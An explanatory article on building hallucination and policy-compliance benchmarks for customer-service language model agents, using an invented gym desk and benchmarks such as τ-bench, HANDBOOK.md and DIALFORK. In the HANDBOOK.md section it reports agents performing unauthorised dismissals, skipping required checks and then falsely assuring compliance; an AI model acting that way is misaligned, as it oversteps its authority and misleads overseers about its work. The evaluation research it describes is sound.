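# Designing domain-specific hallucination benchmarks for deployed task-oriented language model agents

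## What a deployed agent's output is checked against

A task-oriented language model agent is a program in which a language model converses with a user and calls software tools to do a particular job, such as cancelling a booking or processing an insurance claim. The company that runs the agent writes the rules it should follow. Such agents make fluent, confident mistakes, commonly called hallucinations. A domain-specific hallucination benchmark measures how often one agent, in one line of business, breaks the company's rules, contradicts itself, or invents facts and results. General factuality tests use the same questions about the world and the same accepted answers for every model, but the right answer to "Can I have my money back?" depends on the company's refund rule and the date on which the customer paid.

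The language model only takes in and produces text, and other software connects it to the business. At the start of a conversation, that software gives the model a description of each tool and a set of standing instructions, which include the *policy* (the business's written rules). The customer's first message follows. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to use with it, such as a membership number. The software runs the call against the company's records and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, sometimes making several calls before it replies to the customer. The policy, tool descriptions, records, tool results and conversation so far make up the *task context*, which is everything the agent receives or observes in the case. The *trace* is the full record of the run, including every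 message, call, result and change to the data.

A benchmark for such an agent consists of test cases and a scoring rule. Each *test case* fixes the starting state of the records, the customer's aim and the behaviour that the policy requires. The scoring rule turns a trace into a verdict by checking the output against a *reference*, which can be a policy rule, a record, an earlier turn of the conversation or the outside world. The same sentence can pass when checked against one reference and fail against another.

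### A gym's membership desk

Take an invented agent that runs the membership desk of a gym. Its policy has five rules:

- **R1.** Identify the member before discussing the account.
- **R2.** Before cancelling, state the 30-day notice and get an explicit yes.
- **R3.** Refund a payment only within 14 days of the payment.
- **R4.** Give no medical advice.
- **R5.** Pass disputed payments to staff.

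The agent has three tools: *look up member*, which returns a member's record; *cancel*, which ends a membership; and *refund*, which sends a payment back. The refund tool issues any refund the model requests, whatever the date, so only the model can enforce R3. None of the tools can contact the staff, so the agent can follow R5 only by directing the member to them. The records contain one member, who paid 40 euros 20 days ago.

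This member now asks for the 40 euros back. Suppose most gyms refund payments for up to 30 days, and the agent replies, "Gyms refund payments made in the last 30 days, so you can have your 40 euros back." A fact-checker who looked up what gyms usually do would find the first half of the reply true, but it is false at this gym because, under R3, the refund window closed six days ago. The correct reply, that the payment is too old to refund, would look odd to the same fact-checker because it differs from what most gyms do.

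### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers took some time to separate these two kinds of checking, and the word "hallucination" has covered both. It came from pathology and psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that researchers on text generation borrowed it for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. In translation and summarisation, where the source was available for comparison, the field distinguished *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a program summarised the gym's rules and wrote that refunds stay open for 30 days, the error would be intrinsic. A mention of a sauna would be extrinsic even if the gym had one, because the rules don't mention saunas.

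This definition fit chat assistants poorly because people ask them questions without supplying source text. Huang and colleagues therefore divided hallucination into two types. *Factuality hallucination* is a discrepancy between the output and verifiable facts about the world. The output may contradict a known fact, such as by naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, or fabricate one, such as by claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" that never existed. *Faithfulness hallucination* is a departure from the user's input or an inconsistency within the output, and it has three subtypes.

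| Subtype | Example from Huang and colleagues | Counterpart at the gym desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction inconsistency | The user wants a question about the capital of France put into Spanish; the model answers the question | The agent refunds a 20-day-old payment despite R3 |
| Context inconsistency | The source text places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region; the summary places it in mountain ranges | The lookup returns a payment of 40 euros; the reply mentions 50 |
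| Logical inconsistency | The model derives 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3 | The agent declines the refund, then confirms it two turns later although nothing has changed |

The right-hand column stretches the definitions a little. Huang and colleagues mean the *user's* instructions, but at the gym desk the user is only one of two parties who give instructions. A member may clearly instruct the agent to "refund me now", and the agent has to decline. A definition of faithfulness for a deployed agent therefore has to rank the company's policy above the customer's wishes. The survey leaves some room for this, since it exempts departures from the user's instructions that serve safety guidelines. It also treats context mainly as what the user supplied, whereas much of what the gym's agent must be faithful to is in tool results that the member never sees.

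In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected to the survey's scheme on other grounds. They argued that factual error is not a kind of hallucination, because factuality concerns correctness against an established outside source, while hallucination concerns consistency with what the model had access to, either in training or in its input. They kept the older pair of terms, defining an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the input context, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

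Bang and colleagues give two examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a model with training data up to September 2023 names the Tokyo games as the latest, although the 2024 Paris games have since taken place. The answer is out of date, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. In the second, a model receives a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. For Bang and colleagues, the distinction between factual errors and hallucinations matters in practice because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less, but it will not know any more facts.

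A company that runs an agent can use the intrinsic half of this scheme almost unchanged. The training data, however, are a poor reference for the gym, because its manager usually cannot inspect them and a pattern learned from other gyms' websites is a likely cause of the 30-day reply. This leaves two distinct properties. *Factuality* is the agreement of a statement with the outside world, and *faithfulness* is the agreement of an output with the task context.

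An agent can be faithful and still misinform people. If the gym shortened its notice period last week and nobody updated the policy, the agent will still quote 30 days and pass a faithfulness benchmark. Whoever maintains the policy is then at fault. Bang and colleagues raise a related problem, input that contradicts a well-known fact, and say the application determines whether following the input or getting the fact right matters more. For refunds and notice periods, the agent should follow the gym's policy, because the gym makes those rules.

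### The Air Canada case and later rulings

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02,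 including C$650.88 in damages.

The sentence that cost the airline this money was plausible as a statement about airlines, but it contradicted a rule on another page of the same site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision does not establish that the error was a language model hallucination, though people often cite it as one.

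The mechanism is clearer in a German case. The AI chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and, when questioned further, gave them specialist titles that do not exist. According to the May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the parties agreed that the website texts behind the chatbot contained no such claim. The court treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It added that, even under the more lenient standard the company wanted, the company should have foreseen the question and prevented the false answer before launch, partly because it had easily fixed the fault afterwards with an added instruction and a keyword filter.

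The Hamm court allowed a further appeal, so the point is not settled in Germany. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026, but it cites a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from claiming as a defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Courts have also dealt with AI systems that make statements about other people's affairs, with differing results. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) classed the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results as Google's own content and held the company directly liable for false statements in them. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the outcome as an interim injunction for a publishing house that a summary had wrongly linked to subscription scams. Google was set to appeal,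 according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

The Hangzhou Internet Court, by contrast, found a developer not liable in a case described in Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. An AI system had invented a campus of a real university and promised its user 100,000 yuan in compensation. The court held that the system could not make binding declarations, and that the user had to prove both fault by the developer and actual harm. The user had shown no harm. The dispute concerned a developer's system and somebody else's university, so the ruling offers little reassurance to a gym whose agent misstates the gym's own refund rule.

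### The τ-bench family

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks an agent's output against a business's own rules and records. It uses two invented businesses: a shop with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 test cases, and an airline with 50 test cases. Each business has a policy document and tools that read or change its database. The tools enforce some rules themselves, for instance by returning an error for a payment method that the customer does not have on file. Other rules, such as the baggage allowance for each class of passenger, depend on the agent to apply them, much as R3 does at the gym.

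A second language model, the *simulated user*, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one test case it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The annotation for this case lists the only change that should be made to the database, the return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. It also lists two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear in the agent's messages. The agent scores 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and its messages contain both figures, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that processes the right return but omits a figure scores 0.

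This works only if the policy and the customer's wishes together allow exactly one outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction by hand, ran an agent on it, read the trace and removed ambiguities. For the shop, they ran every case more than 40 times. They acknowledge that an agent can reach the right final state and still make a mistake along the way, such as processing a return without the customer's confirmation. In the matching test case for the gym, the simulated user would try to recover the 40 euros, and the annotated final database would be unchanged.

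In the original shop and airline tests, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom business in which the simulated customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent may have to get the customer to turn off airplane mode, for example, and the outcome depends on whether the customer does it. A program builds the test cases from small parts, each with one function that creates a fault, one that repairs it, and one that checks the repair. These parts combine into 2,285 cases, of which the benchmark uses 114. Tying the simulated customer to a mock phone also made it more reliable. It made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in the shop.

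Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026. It added spoken conversations and a banking domain and repaired many of the older test cases, although *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, still reports unsolvable ones. The banking domain changes what the agent has to check its own output against, because *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules over 698 documents that the agent must search during the conversation. An average case requires about 19 of these documents, and some tools appear only in them.

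An agent that never opens the relevant document can break a rule without contradicting anything it has read. This still counts as a failure, because the annotated database state follows from the whole document collection. At release, the best agent succeeded in 25.5% of single attempts, and Barres (2026) reported a best rate of 37.4% by May. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since the best result was still just under 40% when agents received the required documents directly.

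Most businesses don't even have a tidy collection of documents. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether an AI developer can build a customer service agent from handbooks, old support transcripts, spreadsheets and e-mail threads. In some cases the developer can also question a simulated client who knows requirements that appear in none of these records. It has to work out the rules from these sources, and the agent it builds then faces test cases in the style of τ-bench. Agents built by the strongest developer, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. The AI developers searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, and they rarely asked the client questions.

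## Instruction violations: breaking a rule the agent was given

An *instruction violation* is an action, omission or statement that a rule in force forbids. To identify one in a trace, the scorer has to establish that the rule was in force at that moment, that the situation triggered it, and that it forbids what the agent did in that situation. If the gym's agent refunds the 40 euros, all three conditions hold, because R3 is in the policy unchanged, the agent is issuing a refund, and the payment is more than 14 days old. If the agent declines the refund rudely, the gym may lose a customer, but there is no violation because the policy has no rule about manners.

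Violations take four forms, which leave different marks on the trace.

| Form | Rule | Example at the gym desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden action | R3 | The agent refunds a 20-day-old payment |
| Omitted duty | R2 | The agent gets a yes and cancels, but never states the 30-day notice |
| Forbidden statement | R4 | The agent tells a member with a sore knee that the rowing machine is safe |
| Correct outcome without a required check | R1 | The agent discusses a payment with a caller it has not identified, who happens to be the member |

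Scoring an omission requires a deadline. An agent that hasn't mentioned the notice period breaks R2 only when it calls the *cancel* tool, because until then it could still mention the notice. R5 doesn't specify when the agent must direct a member to staff, so the deadline is the end of the conversation. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) divide violations more coarsely into forbidden actions and omitted procedural requirements, such as identification or confirmation. They point out that an omission can lead to a forbidden outcome or leave a permissible action without support.

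Forbidden statements do not change the database. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines an airline run from τ²-Bench in which a customer wants to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two reservations and received full marks. But its instructions forbid subjective comments, and it told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense". They also forbid writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which it did four times.

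AgentPex, Sharma and colleagues' tool, found these breaches by having a language model extract the rules from the agent's instructions and check the trace against them. It also marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling, a step from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Skipping that step is careless, but it is a violation only if a rule in the instructions requires it.

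### Hard cases at the gym desk

R2 requires "an explicit yes" before a cancellation. A member might ask to cancel two memberships, her own and her son's. If the agent states the notice period and she replies, "Go ahead then," the policy does not specify whether that counts as an explicit yes, or whether one yes covers both cancellations.

Automated checkers for airline agents have had trouble with both points. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model that approves or blocks an agent's calls rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", although the policy requires no particular wording. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into programmed checks that accept one change per confirmation. Those checks would have refused five of the six flight bookings that the agent made in successful τ²-Bench runs. Most such refusals occurred because the agent had made a second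 change on a single confirmation. Six bookings is a very small sample, but a stricter reading of one rule would make most of them violations.

People can also disagree about what a rule permits. In a run described in *Soteria* (2026), an airline customer wants to cancel two reservations. The agent upgrades one to business class, which makes it eligible for cancellation, and then cancels both. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a workaround the policy does not permit. τ²-Bench gave the run a full score. It compares the whole final database with the annotated one, so its annotated solution presumably includes the same upgrade.

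The gym's manager has to decide such cases, since a scorer can't resolve them by studying the wording more closely. The test case has to record the decision. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may only fetch a product directly from a catalogue. A run that searches first violates this restriction even if it returns the correct description. The owner of the process decides whether the extra search is acceptable and writes the answer into the case. Until the manager has settled what R2 means, the "Go ahead then" case should count neither for nor against the agent.

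Two rules conflict only if no available action satisfies both, so conflicts are rarer than they seem. Say a member wants a refund for a payment made five days ago that they never authorised. R3 seems to allow the refund, but it only limits refunds and doesn't require any. R5 leaves the matter to staff, so the agent can follow both rules by directing the member to staff.

The result is different if the manager adds a rule that the agent must carry out every cancellation in its first reply. R2 requires it to wait for a yes, so every reply breaks one of the two rules. A violation recorded here would reveal a fault in the policy, and the manager has to say which rule takes priority. Test cases that trigger one rule at a time won't reveal such conflicts. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model trained to audit a travel agent combined ordinary constraints, such as budget, dates and passenger numbers,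 so that several rules applied at once, and this exposed interactions that tests of single rules often miss.

A member who wants the 40 euros may also claim that a manager promised a refund on the phone. The agent has no record of a promise, and members can't waive R3 under the policy, so a refund would be a violation even if the manager did promise one. Likewise, if the member insists that the payment was ten days ago and the record shows 20, the agent should go by the record. Kang and colleagues check their agents with a language model that accepts facts and eligibility only from tool results, but takes the customer's choices and consent from the customer's own messages. At the gym, only the member can give the yes that R2 requires.

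The manager can change R3, though, by adding a line to the agent's standing instructions that extends the refund limit from 14 days to 30 until the end of the month. The agent may then refund the 20-day-old payment. The wording could be identical to what the member reported from the phone call, but the manager wrote this line in a place members can't edit. A test case therefore has to specify who may amend a rule and where a genuine amendment would appear.

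### HANDBOOK.md

The gym's policy fits on a card, but *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey documents as long as the ones companies actually use. Each of its 65 tasks places an agent in one of ten fictional companies, in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics or medical billing. The agent receives a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread e-mail, and 82 tools for working with files, e-mail, chat, a calendar, a ticket system and an online shop. It must also find and read a handbook stored among the files, which is 20 to 124 pages long, with a median of 37. There is no simulated user, and the agent is told not to ask for clarification.

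Experts wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies from their industries. For every task, the task builders then changed details in the base text that decide the outcome, such as who may authorise a dismissal or whether a laboratory result stays valid for six or twelve months. An agent that relies on a version it remembers will apply the wrong rule. The gym could do the same by setting R3's limit at 10 days in one test case and 21 in another.

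Small programs score each attempt by inspecting the final state of the files and services, without any language model. Of the 824 criteria, 592 require an outcome and 232 check for a forbidden one. In one task, the agent must book three exit interviews in a calendar that already contains 283 events. Three criteria check the interviews, and five check that the agent has changed nothing else, including one that requires exactly 286 events at the end. The person who wrote the procedure has also changed one of its rules by e-mail, and the request gives her e-mail precedence, so an agent that follows only the handbook produces a wrong schedule.

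Every model configuration attempted each task four times, and an attempt passed only if it met all the criteria. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best pass rate, 36.2%, and most other leading models were below 25%. By late November, Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as tied at 52.3% on its *DAYJOB* page.

These figures don't give a rate of instruction violations, because an attempt can fail for a missing spreadsheet column as well as for an unauthorised dismissal. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to roughly 46%. They add that the missed criterion was often a control, such as a required approval, so the more lenient score would count some of the most serious failures as passes.

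The researchers also read failed runs and found four recurring patterns, though they give no counts:

- **An immediate request displaces the rule.** One handbook allows involuntary dismissals only with written authorisation from either of two named people. The inbox contains a dismissal order from a vice president who is neither. In every run they examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure in the company chat. In one run it searched for the written authorisation, noted that there was none, and went ahead.
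- **The agent makes the check but acts against the result.** Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a manager had approved a 7,500-dollar item. The approval came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. The model looked up the account, then misidentified the analyst in its reasoning as the finance controller and cleared the item.
- **The agent skips the check and assumes success.** A pharmacy's handbook forbids sending an insurer a request based on laboratory results more than six months old. The result in the folder was one day too old, and the date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.
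- **The final report asserts compliance anyway.** Nearly every failed run ended with a confident assurance that the agent had followed the handbook, and many cited the very sections it had violated.

### Whether a violation is a hallucination

Some of these failures involve a false statement and some, apparently, do not. That matters for the question of whether an instruction violation is itself a hallucination. The argument that it is has three premises:

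1. Any output that is unfaithful to a source the model received is a hallucination.
2. The policy is a source that the model received.
3. Any output that the policy forbids is unfaithful to the policy.

It follows that any output the policy forbids is a hallucination. Premise 1 is close to the definitions of faithfulness hallucination in Huang and colleagues' survey and of intrinsic hallucination in *HalluLens*. Premise 2 is true of the gym because its policy is part of the model's input, as a document to be summarised would be.

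The objection concerns premise 3. A source document describes something, and a summary is unfaithful if it describes that thing differently. R3 is an instruction, and people can understand an instruction and still disobey it. If the agent writes, "Your payment is 20 days old and our limit is 14 days, but I'll make an exception", and issues the refund, it breaks R3 without misstating the rule or the date. If it writes, "Our limit is 30 days", and issues the same refund, it both misstates the rule and breaks it.

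Panavas and colleagues report failures of both kinds. Claude Opus 4.8 cleared the expense after mistaking an analyst for the controller, so its violation rested on a false statement. GPT-5.5 wrote that the required authorisation did not exist and dismissed the employee anyway. No factual error is visible in that run, but one can't be ruled out, because a model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain its output.

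A defender of the argument could reply that giving a refund implies that the rules permit it, and most members would take it that way. But the agent that "makes an exception" denies this in the same message, so the reply fails in the case the objection relies on. The defender could instead count disobedience as "unfaithful", as Huang and colleagues do when they list instruction inconsistency among the hallucinations. Premise 3 is then true by definition, and the dispute is about how to use the word.

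Tools and studies that deal with agents' rules tend to separate rule violations from hallucinations. AgentPex scores breaches of the agent's rules separately from tool arguments that nothing in the conversation supports, which Sharma and colleagues call "hallucinated". *AgentTrustCI* has one set of checks for policy, another for invented identifiers and unsupported claims of action, and a third for the order of steps, but it notes that a real failure can belong to more than one class. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had people label task correctness and policy compliance separately.

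Counting rule violations separately from false statements is most useful when the gym tries to repair its agent. If the agent misreads the refund limit, clearer wording may help. If it quotes the limit correctly and refunds anyway, the gym should make the refund tool reject payments older than 14 days. Panavas and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model. An agent that states a 30-day limit and then issues the refund should receive two labels, one for the false statement and one for the forbidden action. Separate scores can also change which model looks better. On CAR-bench, which scores hallucination tasks separately, Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks but trails it on the hallucination tasks.

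### Correct outcomes without the required check

The programs that score HANDBOOK.md check only the final state. If the laboratory result had been a few days newer, Gemini 3.5 Flash could have submitted a valid request without opening the file, and no check on the final state would have revealed the omission.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) used a verified version of τ²-Bench's airline cases to measure the frequency of near-misses, which are runs that end in the expected database state although the agent changed the records without verifying a condition in the policy. Their method builds on ToolGuard, which uses a language model to turn each written rule into a program that checks a tool call before it changes any data. These programs would normally use a read-only tool to fetch the facts they need, such as a flight's status. Rabinovich and colleagues made them search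 the tool results that the agent had already received instead. If the facts were missing there, the agent had no recorded basis for its decision.

They ran six models 200 times each, with these results:

| Agent | Runs ending in the wrong state | Runs with a state-changing call | Near-misses among runs with such a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 chat | 48.0% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 14.4% |
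| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5% | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 144 | 8.4% |

The often-quoted range of 8 to 17% is a share of runs with at least one state-changing call. Im later cited it as a share of the calls themselves, which is different because one run can contain several calls. Qwen's low figure needs caution because that agent changed records far more often than the others, sometimes unnecessarily. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest wrong outcomes but more near-misses than three of the other models, so a good score on outcomes doesn't guarantee that the agent makes its checks. The check agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. They also relied on the payment method in the original booking, which might no longer be valid.

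The measured rate depends heavily on the program that searches the tool results. When GPT-5.1 Codex wrote the program, the method flagged 17% of all Claude Sonnet 4 runs, and only 41% of the flags were correct. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it, the method flagged 7% of the runs, with no false alarms and no missed cases. Rabinovich and colleagues used the more accurate version for their results. One of the researchers provided the labels used to judge accuracy. The study covers only one airline.

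Whether a near-miss is an instruction violation depends on the wording of the rule. R1 requires the gym's agent to identify the member, so skipping the identification breaks R1 even if the caller is the member. R3 limits the age of a payment but doesn't require the agent to look it up, so an agent that refunds a five-day-old payment without opening the record complies with R3 by luck. Rabinovich and colleagues would count this refund as a violation too, because they expect the agent to establish a fact before acting on it. That is sensible, but a gym that wants to count such refunds as violations should add the lookup to R3.

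### Rules about the whole run

An agent that checks every step can still break a rule, because some rules apply to the whole run. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. The agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval, and no more than $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 each. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The paper uses the term *compositional policy violation* for any run in which each step satisfies the rule applied to it but the whole run breaks a rule.

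The same can happen at the gym if the manager adds a rule that no member may receive more than 60 euros in refunds per month. A member who made two payments of 40 euros last week asks for one back, and then for the other. A check that looks at one refund at a time passes both, because each payment is recent and each amount is below 60 euros, but the rule limits the monthly total, which would be 80 euros.

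Sometimes a check on the total exists but runs too early. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager must review any account with more than 250,000 dollars in past losses. The check runs when the file shows 210,000 dollars and correctly lets the account through. A later document adds a claim of 75,000 dollars, but the check isn't repeated before the insurer issues its quote. Repeating the existing check at that point would be enough, unlike in the purchasing example, where the agent needs a new check on the daily total.

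Their two remaining types arise when several programs or people handle a case in turn. In one example, an insurance application starts with four irregularities, and a rule requires escalation for three or more. Successive programs each remove an irregularity for a defensible reason until only one is left, and the rule never applies. In the other, each program passes on an accurate summary of what it received, but only one of five important facts reaches the human reviewer. The gym's agent works alone, so it is less exposed to these problems, unless it hands a dispute to staff with a summary of the conversation.

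Kurady and colleagues argue from constructed examples and report no experiments, so it is unknown how often such violations occur. They maintain that making step-level checks more accurate cannot help detect these violations. This is true as long as a check sees only the current step. If the *look up member* tool also returned the amount refunded so far this month, a check on the second refund could add 40 to 40 and block that refund.

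When both refunds happen in one conversation, comparing the final records with the expected ones reveals the violation. But a member who returns the next day for the second refund starts a new conversation, and a test case can catch that violation only if its starting records already include the first refund.

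## Procedural deviations: true sentences in the wrong process

An agent can also fail without breaking any rule. Suppose a member writes to the gym's agent to cancel her membership. The agent identifies her, mentions a new yoga class, and asks her which machines she uses and how she rates the showers. She answers, runs out of time and leaves. Everything the agent wrote was true and complied with R1 to R5, but it did not cancel her membership. This is a *procedural deviation*, a departure from the required steps, their order or the set goal.

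A scorer establishes an instruction violation by naming a rule and the moment the agent broke it. The agent in the yoga conversation broke no rule, so the scorer has to compare the conversation with the gym's procedure for cancelling: identify the member, state the notice, get a yes, cancel, confirm. The two kinds of error overlap where the manager has written part of the procedure as a rule. For example, an agent that cancels before stating the notice breaks R2 and also departs from the procedure. If the manager added a rule against detours, the yoga conversation would become a violation too, but the scorer would still need the procedure to identify which turn went wrong and what should have come instead.

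People who run such agents see both kinds. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) list four common failures from 35 business agents on their employer Yellow.ai's platform. One is ignoring an explicit constraint. The other three are omitting a required tool call, taking steps out of order (asking why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether they can), and jumping to the last step, such as a transfer to staff.

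Businesses used *conformance checking* long before they had language models. As *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains, this method compares a log of events with a model of the intended process and lists where each case departs from the model. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies the idea to agents' tool calls. In its opening example, an agent correctly answers the same question about a piece of code in two runs, but in one of them it never retrieves the code.

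At the gym, a check of the log would catch an agent that calls *cancel* before *look up member*. But stating the notice period and digressing about showers involve no tool calls, so those deviations are visible only in the text of the conversation.

### Four ways to corrupt a procedure

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, built a benchmark for finding deviations in the text alone. They use the term *procedural hallucination*, and they describe the intended procedure as a tuple W = (S, A, δ, O):

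- **S** is a set of states, or stages of the conversation. At the gym these could be *greeted*, *identified*, *notice stated*, *confirmed* and *cancelled*.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the agent, such as asking for a membership number or stating the notice.
- **δ** is the transition function. It takes the current state and the user's input and returns the next state, so δ(*notice stated*, "yes") = *confirmed*.
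- **O** is the objective, here the end of the membership if the member still wants that.

A conversation conforms if its turns follow W, whether or not its statements are true, so a scorer can judge conformance without checking facts. Each of the four error types corrupts a different part of W.

| Error type | Part corrupted | At the gym desk, after a request to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong workflow | States, actions and transitions | The agent starts the refund procedure and asks which payment the member wants back |
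| Corrupted step selection | Transitions | The agent asks for the membership number, receives it and asks for it again |
| Replaced goal | Objective | The agent collects opinions about the showers and never returns to the cancellation |
| Competing constraint | Objective, in part | The agent works through the cancellation but asks the member to confirm every detail, including her name |

Burdisso and colleagues describe the agent in such cases as truthful, but that isn't true of all their examples. In one, the agent announces that a customer's apartment viewing is booked when he has given only his name. The agent has skipped several steps, and the announcement is almost certainly false. A gym agent that writes "Your membership is cancelled" without calling *cancel* has also both skipped a step and made a false statement, and it should receive a label for each error.

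The competing constraint may also not be an error, but for a different reason. R2 already requires the agent to get one explicit yes, and a cautious manager might welcome a second. Whether repeated confirmation counts as a deviation depends on how strictly the manager defines the procedure.

### Making labelled errors by seeded replay

To measure how well a method finds deviations, researchers need conversations in which they know where the deviation starts. Burdisso and colleagues produce these by running one conversation several times and introducing a deviation at a chosen point. They start from STAR, a 2020 collection of conversations in which one person played an assistant and another a customer. STAR includes a flowchart for every task and the instructions given to both people. For a doctor's appointment, the flowchart starts with the patient's name, continues with the doctor, day,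 time and symptoms, and then has the assistant check the calendar.

The construction then has four steps:

1. Two copies of the language model Gemma 4 31B take the two roles and hold a conversation. The assistant follows the flowchart, and the customer reveals details gradually.
2. The researchers choose four fork points. In a conversation with T assistant turns, the k-th fork comes just before turn 1 + round((k − 1) · T/4). With eight turns, the forks come before turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.
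3. They run the conversation again with the same *seed*, the number that initialises the random choices a model makes as it picks words. With the same seed and the same input, the model should produce the same text up to the fork.
4. Just before the fork, they add an instruction that tells the assistant to deviate in one of the four ways, and the conversation continues from there.

In two versions of one example, the assistant departs from the procedure without writing anything false. A customer called Mark wants to view an apartment. In the conforming version, the assistant asks which apartment, which day and what time. When its goal is replaced, it offers him co-living spaces, then short-term luxury rentals, then a virtual tour. When the order of steps is inverted, it immediately asks what message he would like to leave for the letting agency.

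The researchers generated 2,134 conforming conversations across 24 tasks in 12 domains, including hotels, banking and medical appointments. They then made 16 deviating versions of each, using four error types at four points, for a total of 36,278 conversations including the originals.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee identical text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a shared server processes requests in batches, and that the make-up of a batch can slightly change the model's word probabilities. Burdisso and colleagues accept minor rewordings before the fork because the assistant is still following the intended procedure.

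Replay is harder for agents with tools, since the records have to match as well. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the recording in their printed output, database changes and test results. Of the other 29, 25 first differed in printed text about the expiry of login tokens. At least 24 of those 25 still ended with matching records, but a live agent might have reacted to the different text. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 of the 71 runs matched the recording on all three measures.

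The gym could avoid the problem by copying the opening of a recorded conversation word for word and restoring the records to their state at that moment. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark for diagnosing failed agents, replays the opening of a successful run exactly before injecting one failure, and contains 12,326 failures made this way. *AgenTracer* (2025) had earlier inserted faults into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), *Who&When Pro* objects that *AgenTracer* regenerates the whole run, so the part before the fault can drift, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

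Thirty volunteers checked DIALFORK's labels on 428 conversations from five tasks. They first rated how well the assistant followed the procedure, from 0 to 100, without knowing whether anyone had tampered with the conversation. When there was no competing constraint, average ratings rose from 14 for the earliest fork to 58 for the latest, and conforming conversations averaged 94. Ratings depended much less on the fork's position when there was a competing constraint, going from 59 to 70.

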